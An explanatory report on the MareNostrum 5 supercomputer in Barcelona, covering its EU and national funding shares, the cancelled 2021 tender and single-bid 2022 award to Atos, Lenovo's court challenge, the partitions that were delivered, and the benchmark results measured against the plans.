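# MareNostrum 5: how Europe and Spain bought, built and opened a supercomputer in Barcelona

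## What MareNostrum 5 is, who paid for it and who owns it

MareNostrum 5 is a supercomputer in Barcelona with a peak performance of 314 petaflops, or 314 million billion calculations per second. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national supercomputing centre, houses and runs it, but the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) owns it. The European Union and European states buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC. The EU, Spain, Türkiye and Portugal paid for MareNostrum 5, and BSC inaugurated it on 21 December 2023.

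The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's opening announcement, *Arrenca MareNostrum 5, el nou supercomputador europeu instal·lat al BSC*, called the machine Europe's largest investment ever in a scientific facility in Spain. When the site won its place in the European programme, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (2019) expected to have the machine running on 31 December 2020. EuroHPC then cancelled its first tender, awarded a second to the French group Atos, and opened the machine almost three years late. The purchase is therefore a fair test of whether several governments can buy something very expensive together, and at what price.

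### What a machine of this class does

A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, called nodes, and a fast network that lets them work on a single problem. MareNostrum 5 has more than 8,000 nodes. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and gives each node some of them. Each node calculates what happens in its boxes over a few minutes of simulated time, swaps results with the nodes handling neighbouring boxes, and starts again. Smaller boxes show more detail but require much more computation, because halving the width of a box in all three directions means eight times as many boxes. BSC expected the new machine to refine climate simulations from features hundreds of kilometres across to processes of a few kilometres. Other uses it listed included drug design, new materials, aircraft design, nuclear fusion and training large language models.

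A supercomputer's speed is measured in flops per second. A flop is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point, and a petaflop is a million billion of these per second. A person doing one sum every second would need about ten billion years to do what MareNostrum 5 does in one second at its peak. The count assumes 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Most chips handle shorter numbers faster, so speeds measured with shorter numbers are much higher and can't be fairly compared with 64-bit speeds.

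A supercomputer's speed can be given as peak performance or Linpack performance. Peak performance is the calculated maximum, which is the number of chips times the operations each can do per clock tick times the ticks per second. It assumes that every arithmetic unit always has numbers to work on, which never happens because data takes time to arrive from memory and from other nodes. Linpack performance is measured by having the machine solve a very large system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. This takes roughly ⅔*n*³ operations by the standard method, and dividing that count by the running time gives the speed. The Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, uses Linpack performance. For JUPITER, a newer and larger machine in Germany, EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* lists 1,000 petaflops sustained against a peak of 1,226, or about 82%. The plans for MareNostrum 5 give peak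 figures, which a buyer can work out before any hardware arrives.

EU law classes supercomputers by computing speed. A petascale computer reaches at least one petaflop. MareNostrum 5 is "pre-exascale", which means more than 100 petaflops and less than 1,000, the exascale mark. The main block of its predecessor, MareNostrum 4, had a peak of 11.1 petaflops, according to Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2020).

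### How EuroHPC buys and owns a machine

Those definitions come from the law that created EuroHPC, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/1488* (2018). Europe wanted computers that would rank among the top three in the world, and the Council reasoned that no single European country could pay for everything this required. EuroHPC's members are the EU, the participating states and two private associations of companies and research bodies. The Commission and the states sit on a Governing Board, which decides on purchases.

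The regulation sets a fixed order of steps for acquiring a pre-exascale machine. EuroHPC first invites computing centres to apply to become a "hosting entity", the organisation that will house and run the machine. Independent experts assess the applications on criteria that include the centre's experience, its building and the total cost of ownership (the purchase price plus operating costs for as long as EuroHPC owns the machine). The host's government must show in advance that it, or the group of states behind the bid, will cover whatever the EU does not. The Governing Board picks the hosts, and each signs a hosting agreement that sets out its rights and duties. EuroHPC opens a tender for the hardware only after these agreements are signed.

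EuroHPC signs the purchase contract and owns the whole machine, although the EU pays at most half of the purchase cost and half of the operating costs. The states pay the rest, and in return they get computing time and, possibly, the machine itself later on. Starting four years after the machine passes its acceptance test, the board may transfer it to the host, sell it or scrap it. A host that takes over a machine before it has fully depreciated has to pay EuroHPC the remaining value. If the board scraps the machine, EuroHPC and the host share the cost equally.

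Only those who contribute to a machine's cost can vote on buying and running it, and their votes are proportional to their contributions. For MareNostrum 5, the EU had about half the votes and the states behind the Spanish bid had the other half, which was awkward when the two sides disagreed over a supplier in 2021.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) replaced the 2018 regulation before the second tender began, but the older scheme still shaped this purchase. EuroHPC JU's *Annual accounts of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* for 2022 describe the three pre-exascale machines as a legacy of the 2018 regulation, and the EU's money for MareNostrum 5 came from the two programmes named there, Horizon 2020 (research) and the Connecting Europe Facility (infrastructure).

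### Three bids for three sites

The call for pre-exascale hosts closed on 4 April 2019. The European Commission's *EuroHPC JU* (2019) reported that it drew three proposals, from CSC in Finland, Cineca in Italy and BSC in Spain. Fourteen countries backed the proposals, which were worth more than €650 million in total. On 7 June the Commission announced eight sites, which Agence Europe's *EU selects eight sites to host new supercomputers* listed. Five were for smaller petascale machines. The three pre-exascale sites were Kajaani in Finland, where the machine became LUMI, Bologna in Italy, where it became Leonardo, and Barcelona. Every pre-exascale bidder therefore got a machine. The experts could have rejected a weak proposal, but Barcelona did not have to beat another bidder.

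The Spanish government had raised the bid at a summit with Portugal in November 2018 and won Portuguese support; Turkey, Croatia and Ireland joined later. The plan at that point was for a 200-petaflop system, split between the deconsecrated chapel that housed the earlier MareNostrum machines and the lower floors of BSC's new building next door. The bid also included a small experimental platform for European-made computing technology, the only one that EuroHPC agreed to finance. BSC's director, Mateo Valero, argued that Europe could not remain so dependent on technology from other continents.

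When the hosting agreements followed, Data Center Dynamics reported that all three large machines were expected to be running by the end of 2020, but none was. LUMI was inaugurated in June 2022, Leonardo in November 2022, and the Barcelona machine a year after that.

### Four figures for one machine

Published prices for MareNostrum 5 range from €151.4 million to €223 million. Most of the spread disappears once one asks what each figure includes.

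The oldest figure is €223 million. The Spanish government's website published it in June 2019, in La Moncloa's *MareNostrum 5 to include experimental platform* (2019), before any supplier had quoted a price. It was the planned budget for procurement, installation and operational maintenance over five years, half of it from the EU. FCCN, the digital services unit of Portugal's science foundation, was still giving €223 million as the total budget in December 2023.

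The two middle figures belong to the second tender, which EuroHPC launched in December 2021. The award notice, EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of Supercomputer MareNostrum 5* (2022), gives €151.41 million as the total value of the procurement and €151.40 million as the value of the contract with Bull SAS, the Atos company that signed it on 16 June 2022. The notice's title lists everything the money bought, which does not include running the machine. EuroHPC JU's *MareNostrum5* (2022), the press release of the same day, confusingly called €151.41 million the "total budget". A later EuroHPC JU presentation makes clear that the budgets it lists cover acquisition only, and that EuroHPC also pays half the operating costs of pre-exascale machines.

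The €202 million that BSC announced at the inauguration included €151.4 million for acquiring the machine. BSC gave no breakdown of the remaining €50.6 million, which most likely covers operating costs. Hardware and software maintenance cannot explain it, since the Bull contract already includes both. EuroHPC JU's 2022 accounts list separate grants for the operating costs of LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5. They also note that the hosts had already spent money on site preparation, staff and operations, which they could claim back once their machines were in service. BSC, too, described both acquisition and operation as jointly funded. If EuroHPC also paid half of the €50.6 million, its operating grant would be about €25 million.

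Some of the building work had its own budget, and it is unclear how much of that money is included in the €202 million. According to the funding agreement in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 23 de diciembre de 2020* (2020), the science ministry put €7 million into the data centre under a scheme with the EU's regional development fund, and the Catalan government had added about €1.2 million in 2018 and 2019 to prepare the site. Data Center Dynamics reported that by mid-2021 BSC had installed transformers for 20 megawatts and cooling towers for 17, with room for later machines.

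The planned cost of €223 million should be compared with the final €202 million, because both cover buying and running the machine. The final total was €21 million lower, even though the machine's peak performance was one and a half times what was planned. This can't be called a pure saving, though, because BSC did not state how many years of operation its total included.

In October 2024, EuroHPC told BSC that it would charge the contractor €13.5 million in damages for late delivery, with part of any compensation due to BSC (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Resolución de 9 de diciembre de 2025*, 2025). The damages are about 9% of the contract price and would reduce the net price to about €138 million. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) later announced a €129 million extension for AI, which none of the four figures includes.

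### Who paid what

The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported that the EU contributed 50% of the funding, Spain 35.13%, Türkiye 9.87% and Portugal 5%, but it did not specify which total the percentages apply to. The split fits the purchase well. Spain's share of the contract price would be €53.2 million, close to the €51 million in recovery-plan money for acquiring the machine listed in the 2025 document in the Spanish gazette. Its share of the €202 million would be €71 million. The split may also apply to the operating costs, but the €51 million can't be used to check that because it was only for the acquisition.

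| Funder | Share | Of the €151.4 million contract | Of €202 million, if the same split holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, through EuroHPC | 50% | €75.7 million | €101.0 million |
| Spain | 35.13% | €53.2 million | €71.0 million |
| Türkiye | 9.87% | €14.9 million | €19.9 million |
| Portugal | 5% | €7.6 million | €10.1 million |

Croatia and Ireland backed the bid in 2019 but have no share here. FCCN's *MareNostrum 5* page still names Croatia as a funder, but the four percentages add up to 100 without it.

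Three Spanish institutions back Spain's part through the BSC consortium: the science ministry, the Catalan government and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC), a public technical university. Their nominal shares of 60%, 30% and 10% describe contributions to the whole centre over ten years, not how they divided Spain's €53.2 million share of the purchase. The recovery plan provided €51 million of that share, leaving only about €2 million to come from other sources. UPC contributes at least €2 million a year in kind to the centre by lending it professors and administrative staff and providing buildings, including the chapel.

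The ministry originally agreed, in December 2020, to lend BSC €47.9 million without interest for the purchase. BSC was to repay it in seven yearly instalments from 2023 to 2029. The recovery plan later paid for the machine instead, so BSC no longer needed the loan. It made the first two repayments and returned the remaining €34.2 million early in 2025.

Portugal also used its recovery plan. Both countries' plans spend money from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund, so the even split between Brussels and the states is partly an accounting distinction. Spain's €51 million, Portugal's €7.6 million and the EU's direct half add up to about €134 million, which means nearly nine-tenths of the €151.4 million came from EU funds. The 2018 regulation allowed such arrangements, since EU money that reaches a project as co-financing for a state's own programme does not count towards the ceiling on the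 EU's contribution.

### Who gets the computing time

The EU's share of the machine's time must match its share of the total cost of ownership, and may not exceed 50%. EuroHPC provided half the funding, so it gets the maximum. It distributes the time through European calls for proposals, in which independent experts judge the projects. Researchers with public funding pay nothing, while companies that want time for commercial work pay a market price.

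The other half belongs to Spain, Türkiye and Portugal, and the regulation left them to agree on how to divide it. FCCN put Portugal's part at about 5% of the machine's capacity, the same as its share of the funding. If the other two countries' parts also match their funding, Spain has about 35% of the time and Türkiye about 10%. Portugal hands out its hours through national competitions, and Spain does so through the Spanish Supercomputing Network, a group of computing centres that BSC coordinates. BSC warned at the opening that some excellent projects would still get no time, even with a far larger machine to share.

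## Choosing the supplier: the cancelled tender of 2021 and the award of 2022

The European Commission opened the first tender on 28 November 2019 on behalf of EuroHPC, which could not yet run its own purchases. The call covered all three pre-exascale machines, each in its own lot. Two lots led to LUMI and Leonardo. Lot 2, for Barcelona, ended without a contract after exactly eighteen months.

### How EuroHPC scored the bids

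The procedure was a competitive dialogue, in which the buyer discusses possible designs with companies before they make binding offers. For Barcelona, EuroHPC wanted a peak performance of at least 200 petaflops. Press reports name two rival bids, one from Atos and a joint one from the American company IBM and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. IBM had been the prime contractor for BSC's MareNostrum 4, and Lenovo had supplied most of its servers, according to The Next Platform's *Atos Wins MareNostrum 5 Deal At Barcelona Supercomputing Center*.

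A lawsuit over Leonardo later made the scoring rules public. The EU General Court's judgment, *Lenovo Global Technology Belgium BV v European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (2022), lists four criteria worth 120 points in total: 40 for the technical value of the design, 45 for cost performance, 20 for quality of services and 15 for EU added value. Barcelona's lot was part of the same call, so its bidders very probably faced the same or nearly the same scoring.

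To score cost performance, the evaluators combined the machine's speed on test programs, its total cost of ownership and the quality of the bidder's performance analysis into one number. They divided each bidder's number by the highest one and multiplied by 45, so the best bid on this criterion got all 45 marks.

The EU added value criterion assessed the bidder's contribution to European technology. Bidders could earn six points for strengthening the EU's digital supply chain, six for using European technologies (including the results of EU-funded research) and three for working with the host or developing new technology jointly. The criterion made up only an eighth of the total, but a bid that scored below its minimum was eliminated, regardless of the machine's speed or price.

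### A vote that needed both Brussels and Madrid

Once the evaluators had picked a tender, EuroHPC's Governing Board had to approve it. The statutes in force at the time, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2018)8* (2018), required the board to seek consensus and to vote if that failed. The EU held half the votes and cast them as a block. Approval needed at least 75% of all votes, including those of absent members, so staying away had the same effect as voting no.

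Since the states' votes followed their funding, the shares that applied to the finished machine would have given Spain 35.13% of the votes, Türkiye 9.87% and Portugal 5%. The EU, Türkiye and Portugal together would have had 64.87%, about ten points short of the required majority. The three states without the EU would have had only 50%. The Commission and Spain therefore each had a veto, and the two smaller funders could not break a deadlock between them. The shares may have been different in 2021, because Croatia and Ireland had also backed the original bid, but Spain kept its veto as long as it paid for more than a quarter of the machine.

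### Why EuroHPC cancelled

The board cancelled the tender on 28 May 2021 by its Decision No 10/2021, according to the 2021 activity report (EuroHPC JU, 2022). Data Center Dynamics later gave the date as July 2021, which is probably when the trade press first reported the cancellation.

EuroHPC and the press gave three explanations for the cancellation. In the cancellation document, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, EuroHPC wrote that it cancelled because the vote to adopt the selected tender "did not achieve the needed majority". EuroHPC's executive director, Anders Dam Jensen, reportedly told the bidding companies that the specifications were no longer sufficient. BSC's operations director, Sergi Girona, also spoke of changed specifications, and EuroHPC attributed the changes to the pandemic in its activity report. Politico reported a political deadlock in which, according to HPCwire's summary,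 the Commission's representatives favoured Atos and Spain's favoured IBM and Lenovo.

The deadlock is consistent with the failed vote, because the voting rule could not resolve a disagreement between the Commission and Spain. Politico also gave a reason for the disagreement, which Data Center Dynamics repeated. In a preliminary assessment by EuroHPC's advisory boards, IBM reportedly came first on quality and price but missed the required threshold for EU added value. The boards then recommended Atos, and Spain would not accept it. This is plausible, because the threshold could produce such a result, but Politico is the only original source for the claim.

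Tech Monitor, also drawing on Politico, described the dispute as one between Spain and France. France may well have wanted Atos to win, but it was not paying for the machine, so it had no vote on the award and could have influenced it only through the Commission.

The explanation about specifications has some merit too. EuroHPC probably raised its performance requirement considerably when it reopened the purchase. The earlier figure of 200 petaflops was for peak performance. The new minimum of 205 was probably for Linpack performance, because the machine that Atos went on to offer had a planned Linpack performance of 205 petaflops and a peak of 314. EuroHPC also put medical research at the top of the list of uses. But outdated specifications would have been a reason to withdraw the call earlier, before the evaluators selected a tender and the board voted on it. Most likely the deadlock forced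 the cancellation, and the new requirements made it easier to explain.

BSC did not expect to lose much time. That summer, Girona said the tender would reopen shortly and that parts of the system should still be ready for installation by the end of 2021. EuroHPC did not reopen the tender until December.

### European industry or the best machine

The argument for Atos was that Europe needs its own supercomputer industry and has to place orders to get one. Mark Parsons, who directs the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, told Tech Monitor that other governments use their largest machines to support domestic companies. Intel, AMD and Nvidia benefit from big American government orders during research and development. Parsons believed that Fujitsu would never have developed its A64FX processor without Japan's national supercomputer project. Few customers buy machines of this size,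 so if Europe's public buyers always choose the best foreign offer, a European manufacturer may never get the orders it needs to catch up. Filipe Oliveira, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, added that without its own know-how Europe would depend on other powers, and that relations with the United States under President Trump had shown the risk.

The trouble with this argument is that little of an Atos supercomputer is European. Parsons praised the company's products but noted that it has to build them with partners such as Intel. In the Leonardo tender, the components in both Atos's and Lenovo's bids came overwhelmingly from outside the EU, and EuroHPC's evaluators described the use of European technology in the winning bid as limited. Much of the money for hardware would have gone to American chip companies whichever bidder won. Supporters of Atos could answer that design, assembly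 and software work would stay in Europe, and the evaluators gave the company credit for that. A future European processor would also need a manufacturer willing to build it into a large machine.

A Spanish government spokesperson said, "We expect the best supercomputer possible for the researchers." Maria Demertzis of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, found it strange that a turn to protectionism should start with research, which gains more than most fields from international cooperation. Her point is strong because if Europe buys a slower machine to help its industry, scientists have to use it for years while a company gets the benefit.

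But a machine with the best specifications is of no use if its parts do not arrive. The Leonardo evaluators marked Lenovo down because its bid took no account of possible export controls on key components. That is a good reason to examine every bidder's supply chain, but a weaker reason to prefer a European company that also buys its chips abroad. Atos already had contracts for four other EuroHPC machines and was supplying part of a fifth, so it is doubtful that its future depended on the Barcelona contract. If IBM and Lenovo did offer more computing for less money, Spain had the better case on this purchase.

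### Lenovo's challenge to the Leonardo award

Lenovo had meanwhile taken the same question to court. In December 2020 its Belgian subsidiary asked the EU's General Court to annul the Leonardo award. The judgment omits the names of the other bidders, but the winner was Atos, and the other finalist was Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American company that had won the Finnish lot.

| Criterion | Maximum | Atos | HPE | Lenovo |
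|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical value | 40 | 38.38 | 33.89 | 35.65 |
| Cost performance | 45 | 44.50 | 45.00 | 36.09 |
| Quality of services | 20 | 19.50 | 17.50 | 19.00 |
| EU added value | 15 | 14.00 | 10.50 | 10.00 |
| Total | 120 | 116.38 | 106.89 | 100.74 |

Lenovo argued that the EU added value criterion was unrelated to the computer EuroHPC was buying. It said the criterion measured the condition of Europe's technology sector, which does not make a computer better, and put companies with fewer European suppliers at a disadvantage. Lenovo also considered its supply sources much the same as Atos's and saw no reason for its lower score. Other complaints concerned the performance figures, the fixed price and the security of the supply chain.

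The court dismissed the whole case on 19 October 2022. It held that public buyers may use criteria that are not purely economic, provided that these are linked to the contract, announced in advance and free of discrimination. The disputed criterion was linked to the contract because EuroHPC was buying Leonardo partly to strengthen European supercomputing. HPE's win in Finland showed that companies from outside the EU could do well under the same criterion. The court checked the scores only for obvious errors, and it found real differences between the bids. For example, Atos had offered the equivalent of 7.75 full-time staff for collaboration, while Lenovo had offered two. EuroHPC admitted using a wrong minimum value in one speed test, but correcting it would have raised Lenovo's cost score only from 36.09 to 36.71.

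The table also shows that the disputed criterion did not decide the Leonardo contract. Without it, Atos would still have led with 102.38 points to HPE's 96.39 and Lenovo's 90.74.

Barcelona was different, if Politico's account is right, because the criterion eliminated the bid that led on quality and price. The General Court never had to judge a case like that. It accepted the criterion partly because 15 points out of 120 made it secondary, and it noted that Lenovo had not scored low enough to face disqualification. The ruling therefore supports scoring bids for EU added value, but leaves some doubt about using a minimum score to exclude the leading bidder. EuroHPC cited the Barcelona cancellation in its own defence, arguing that with Lot 2 abandoned there was no risk of repeating the alleged illegality.

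### The second tender

The Governing Board approved a new call on 1 December 2021, and EuroHPC published it two days later. This time it used an open procedure, in which any interested company can submit a complete bid without preliminary dialogue. The EuroHPC JU contract notice gave the estimated value, a contract length of six years and a deadline of 31 January 2022. EuroHPC then moved the deadline to 21 February (EuroHPC JU, *New call to acquire a world-class supercomputer in Spain*, 2021), which gave bidders eighty days instead of fifty-nine.

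EuroHPC's new founding regulation, in force since August 2021, allowed the board to restrict who could supply a supercomputer for reasons of security or strategic autonomy. But the contract notice listed the purchase as covered by the Government Procurement Agreement, the international treaty that opens public contracts to companies from its member countries. The scoring of bids still favoured European technology.

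The award notice gives the weights as 50 for technical value, 10 for services, 15 for EU added value and 45 for cost. They add up to 120, so they cannot be percentages. They are almost certainly points, because the first call also used a 120-point scale. On that scale, EU added value was worth 12.5% of the total, the same as in the first tender, even though a dispute over this criterion had helped to cause that tender's cancellation six months earlier. Compared with the Leonardo scoring, EuroHPC had moved ten points from services to technical value and kept the other weights unchanged.

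EuroHPC received one bid, from Bull SAS, the Atos company that builds its supercomputers. The two sides signed the contract on 16 June 2022, and EuroHPC expected Bull to subcontract about 59% of it.

### Both camps in one machine

The subcontracting explains a good deal about how the deadlock ended, because Atos's former rivals, Lenovo and IBM, both contributed large parts of the machine. As prime contractor, Atos was responsible for delivering the whole system, and it built the accelerated partition itself. ParTec, a German supercomputing company, helped to coordinate the project and provided the general-purpose partition, built by Lenovo, and the storage, which runs on IBM's technology. M+E Daily's *Atos Awarded MareNostrum5 Supercomputer Contract by EuroHPC*, a reprinted Atos press release, describes this division of labour.

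| Company | Role in MareNostrum 5 |
|---|---|
| Atos (Bull SAS) | Prime contractor; accelerated partition |
| ParTec | Technical coordination; provides the Lenovo and IBM parts |
| Lenovo | General-purpose partition |
| IBM | Storage |

Both sides of the 2021 dispute could be reasonably content with this arrangement. The Commission had a European prime contractor, and Spain had a large block of Lenovo servers and an IBM storage system. It worked well as a compromise, although nobody involved has described it as a deliberate one. On 29 June 2022, thirteen days after the contract was signed, Lenovo's lawyers were in court in Luxembourg arguing against EuroHPC's way of choosing suppliers, even as the company prepared to supply servers for a EuroHPC machine.

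The system's main processors are from Intel, and its graphics processors and network are from Nvidia, so Atos's description of it as "fully manufactured in Europe" is true only of the assembly, at most. The Next Platform noted that the design had no European processor, and suspected that this was why EuroHPC and BSC had said so little about the hardware when they announced the award.

### What one bid shows about competition

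Neither HPE nor Nvidia submitted a bid, although The Next Platform also wrote that Atos had beaten them and that it could see no other practical alternatives. Because Atos was the only bidder, EuroHPC could check the offer against its requirements but had no other offer to compare it with. If EuroHPC still scored cost performance relative to the best bid, Atos automatically got all 45 points for it.

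The terms suggest that the seller was under little pressure. The contract price was €10,000 below the published estimate of €151.41 million, and the planned Linpack performance matched EuroHPC's minimum of 205 petaflops, assuming that the minimum referred to Linpack. The price alone is weak evidence, because supercomputer buyers often fix the budget and let companies compete on how much computing power they offer for it. A rival bidder would probably have affected the performance more than the price. The new machine was much faster than the one planned in 2019, but chips had improved since then, which would have helped any bidder.

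The simplest explanation for the single bid is that IBM and Lenovo had no reason to bid against a team they belonged to. They had already spent a long time on an offer that failed, reportedly because of a criterion that had not changed, and as subcontractors they could sell their equipment without having to meet it. A single bid does not show that EuroHPC rigged the tender or that nobody else could have built the machine. Leonardo had attracted six offers under nearly the same criteria, and three of them reached the final round. Suppliers may have competed when Atos and ParTec chose their partners, but EuroHPC would have benefited only if the bidder passed the savings on.

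EuroHPC's orders did not keep Atos out of financial trouble. The French state has since separated Bull from the heavily indebted group and now owns it, according to Reuters' *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*. EuroHPC still buys from Bull and gave it the largest order in its history, €387.8 million for a new machine next to LUMI in Finland. AMD will supply the processors and IBM will again supply the storage.

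## What was delivered: the Nvidia H100 partition, the other partitions and the Top500 results

Atos and its partners delivered two large partitions, which together run the Linpack test slightly faster than planned in 2022. The plan also included two small partitions for newer chips, but neither was finished as of October 2025.

### The accelerated partition

The accelerated partition provides more than four-fifths of the machine's computing speed. It has 1,120 nodes, each with two 40-core Intel processors and four Nvidia H100 graphics processors, which makes 4,480 H100s. A graphics processor contains thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, and simulations and neural networks both consist largely of such work. Each H100 has a peak of 58 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop), so a node has 232. Atos's research laboratories in France designed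 the node mainly for this machine, according to BSC's own technical paper, *Introducing MareNostrum5* (Banchelli, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2025).

Each H100 has 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits right beside the chip. Sources disagree about its generation. A BSC paper by Banchelli and colleagues lists HBM2e, BSC's user documentation lists HBM2, and some other descriptions list HBM3, the faster type used in the common 80 GB server version of the H100. The paper is the most detailed source, so HBM2e is probably right. The type matters because in many simulations the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data, so faster memory would speed up the program more than a faster chip would.

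Within a node, NVLink connects each pair of H100s at 150 GB per second in each direction. Separate links connect the H100s to the Intel processors, which have their own 512 GB of memory. Each H100 also has its own connection to the machine's network, at 25 GB per second in each direction. This is about a sixth of the NVLink speed, so programmers try to put the tasks that exchange the most data on H100s in the same node.

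Water at 32 to 42 °C cools all the components of these nodes directly. Outside air can usually cool water that warm without refrigeration, even in Barcelona. A node draws about 3.5 kilowatts during the Linpack test.

### The general-purpose partition, storage and network

The general-purpose partition is for programs that run on ordinary processors. Its 6,480 nodes each have two 56-core Intel processors, for a total of 725,760 cores. Most nodes have 256 GB of memory, but 216 have a terabyte. Another 72 have processors with 128 GB of built-in high-bandwidth memory, which helps programs limited by memory speed. Lenovo assembled the servers in Budapest and advertised the partition as the Top500's fastest general-purpose cluster with x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make (Lenovo, 2024).

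The disk system can hold 248 petabytes, and a flash system can hold another 2.8 petabytes of data that users need often. Tape libraries add 400 petabytes for long-term storage. The disks read and write at 1.2 to 1.6 terabytes per second. At that speed, saving everything in the H100s' memory would take three to four minutes, which matters for long calculations that have to save their state regularly in case a node fails.

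The network has 324 switches and divides the nodes into "islands" of either 160 accelerated nodes (640 H100s) or 2,160 general-purpose nodes. All the nodes in an island can communicate at full speed at the same time. If every node sends data to another island at once, however, the accelerated nodes get half their normal speed and the general-purpose nodes two-thirds. Limiting the capacity between islands saved on switches and cables, and it affects only the largest jobs.

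### Delivery against the plan

In June 2022 a European Commission expert, Leonardo Flores, presented the planned Linpack performance of four partitions, which HPCwire reported.

| Partition | Planned Linpack performance, petaflops | Measured, petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated (Nvidia H100) | 163 | 175.30 |
| General-purpose (Intel) | 36 | 40.10 |
| Next-generation general-purpose (Nvidia Grace) | 2 | None published |
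| Next-generation accelerated (Intel Rialto Bridge) | 4 | None |
| Total | 205 | 215.40 |

The two main partitions exceeded their own targets by 8% and 11%. Together they exceeded the target for the whole machine by 5%, so EuroHPC eventually got the computing speed it had ordered even without the small partitions. In the first Top500 test, in November 2023, the two main partitions had reached only 178.30 petaflops together.

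The first of the small partitions was to have Grace processors, which Nvidia bases on designs from the British company Arm. In October 2024, BSC's Sergi Girona described it as 408 nodes in seven racks and marked it as work in progress. A year later, Vicente (2025) still listed it as work in progress in *MareNostrum 5 System and Support*. Its absence from the Top500 is weak evidence that it remains unfinished, because at 2 petaflops it would probably be too slow for the list.

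The other small partition was meant to use Rialto Bridge, a graphics processor that Intel was developing, but Intel cancelled the chip in March 2023, nine months after EuroHPC signed the contract. BSC had not announced a replacement by October 2025, when Vicente listed the partition among the things to come next.

These partitions would have supplied only 3% of the planned speed. The greater loss is the chance for researchers to test their programs on Arm-based processors and on graphics processors not made by Nvidia.

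The headline peak of 314 petaflops also includes the unfinished partitions. Girona's later total of 315.2 consists of 260 for the accelerated partition, 46.4 for the general-purpose one and 8.8 for the two small ones, so the two working partitions have a peak of about 306 petaflops. FCCN gives a lower total of 295.81, which is the sum of the peaks in the Top500. Most of the gap between 306 and 295.81 probably comes from the accelerated partition, because BSC used 1,080 of that partition's 1,120 nodes for the Top500 test.

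### Why one machine has several speeds

The peak of a general-purpose node is easy to work out. It has 112 cores, each of which can perform 32 operations per clock tick, and the clock ticks two billion times per second:

112 × 32 × 2 billion ≈ 7.17 trillion operations per second, or 7.17 teraflops.

Even this figure is a convention, because the processors can run faster than their nominal two gigahertz. Banchelli and colleagues measured 8.64 teraflops on a node with a small program that did only arithmetic.

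Linpack comes fairly close to the peak because it uses each number many times. Solving a system of *n* equations takes roughly ⅔*n*³ operations on *n*² coefficients, or about ⅔*n* operations per coefficient. According to TOP500's *MareNostrum 5 ACC*, the accelerated partition solved a system with about 6.2 million unknowns. That means some four million operations per coefficient, which leaves ample time to fetch the next numbers while the chips are calculating. At 175.30 petaflops, the calculation takes about 15 minutes.

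The general-purpose partition reached 89% of its peak in this test, and the accelerated partition 70%. Part of the gap arises inside the nodes, since a single accelerated node reaches 77% of its peak and a single general-purpose node 92%. The rest arises when many nodes work together. An accelerated node has 32 times the peak of a general-purpose node but only eight times the network capacity, so it has a quarter as much network capacity relative to its peak.

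The HPCG test produces very different results. It also solves a system of equations, but one in which each unknown depends on only a few neighbours, as in a simulation of air or heat. Nearly all the coefficients are zero, and the program uses each nonzero one for just one multiplication and one addition before it needs the next. A general-purpose node could do about 93 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one 64-bit number, but the test requires only two per number, so most of the node's computing capacity goes unused.

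| Test | Accelerated partition | Share of peak | General-purpose partition | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack | 175.30 petaflops | 70% | 40.10 petaflops | 89% |
| HPCG | 1.15 petaflops | 0.48% | 0.48 petaflops | 1.08% |

All supercomputers score much lower on HPCG than on Linpack, but the gap is wider for the accelerated partition than for most machines with similar chips. In the June 2026 HPCG list from TOP500 (2026), its HPCG score is 0.65% of its Linpack score, compared with about 1.0% to 1.3% for five machines with the 80 GB version of the H100. EuroHPC's older machine Leonardo is 1.4 times as fast as the accelerated partition on Linpack but 2.7 times as fast on HPCG. The most likely reason is slower memory. The network is very unlikely to be the cause, because a single node achieves about the same share of its peak (0.46%) as 1,024 nodes do together.

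Most scientific programs fall somewhere between the two tests. One example is SOD2D, a BSC program that simulates air flowing around aircraft. Girona reported that one H100 does the work of 560 Intel cores when running SOD2D, while the Linpack results imply about 710 cores and the HPCG results about 410. SOD2D can simulate a full aircraft in 12 hours on 100 H100s, or 2% of the partition. The same job took several days on 70% of MareNostrum 4.

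How well a program uses the machine also depends on how many nodes it can keep busy. Banchelli and colleagues simulated an aircraft about to land, dividing the air around it into 1.79 billion cells. On the general-purpose partition, the speed rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes up to 540, but with 2,160 nodes it was about half of what perfect scaling would give, because each node had so few cells that it spent much of its time exchanging data with other nodes. In *HORSES3D-GPU*, Ntoukas, Rubio and colleagues (2026) reported better results on the accelerated partition, where their own airflow program ran efficiently on 2,048 H100s. They found that each H100 needs at least 16,000 to 20,000 pieces of the simulated space to work on.

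### From 18 exaflops of "AI performance" to 1.8

When EuroHPC awarded the contract, Nvidia told HPCwire that the machine would deliver 18 exaflops of AI performance. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, so Nvidia's figure is about a hundred times the Linpack result. Girona's slides list 4.48 exaflops for AI, and BSC measured 1.836 exaflops in a test.

Much of the difference comes from the length of the numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors that would ruin many simulations, so they can use 16-bit numbers with two or three significant digits, or even 8-bit numbers with about one. The H100 has special circuits, called tensor cores, for calculating with these shorter numbers.

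| Figure | Number format | Total, exaflops | Per H100, petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's claim | Probably 8-bit, with sparsity | 18 | 4.0 |
| BSC's peak | 16-bit | 4.48 | 1.0 |
| HPL-MxP, measured | Mixed | 1.836 | 0.43 |
| Linpack, measured | 64-bit | 0.175 | 0.04 |

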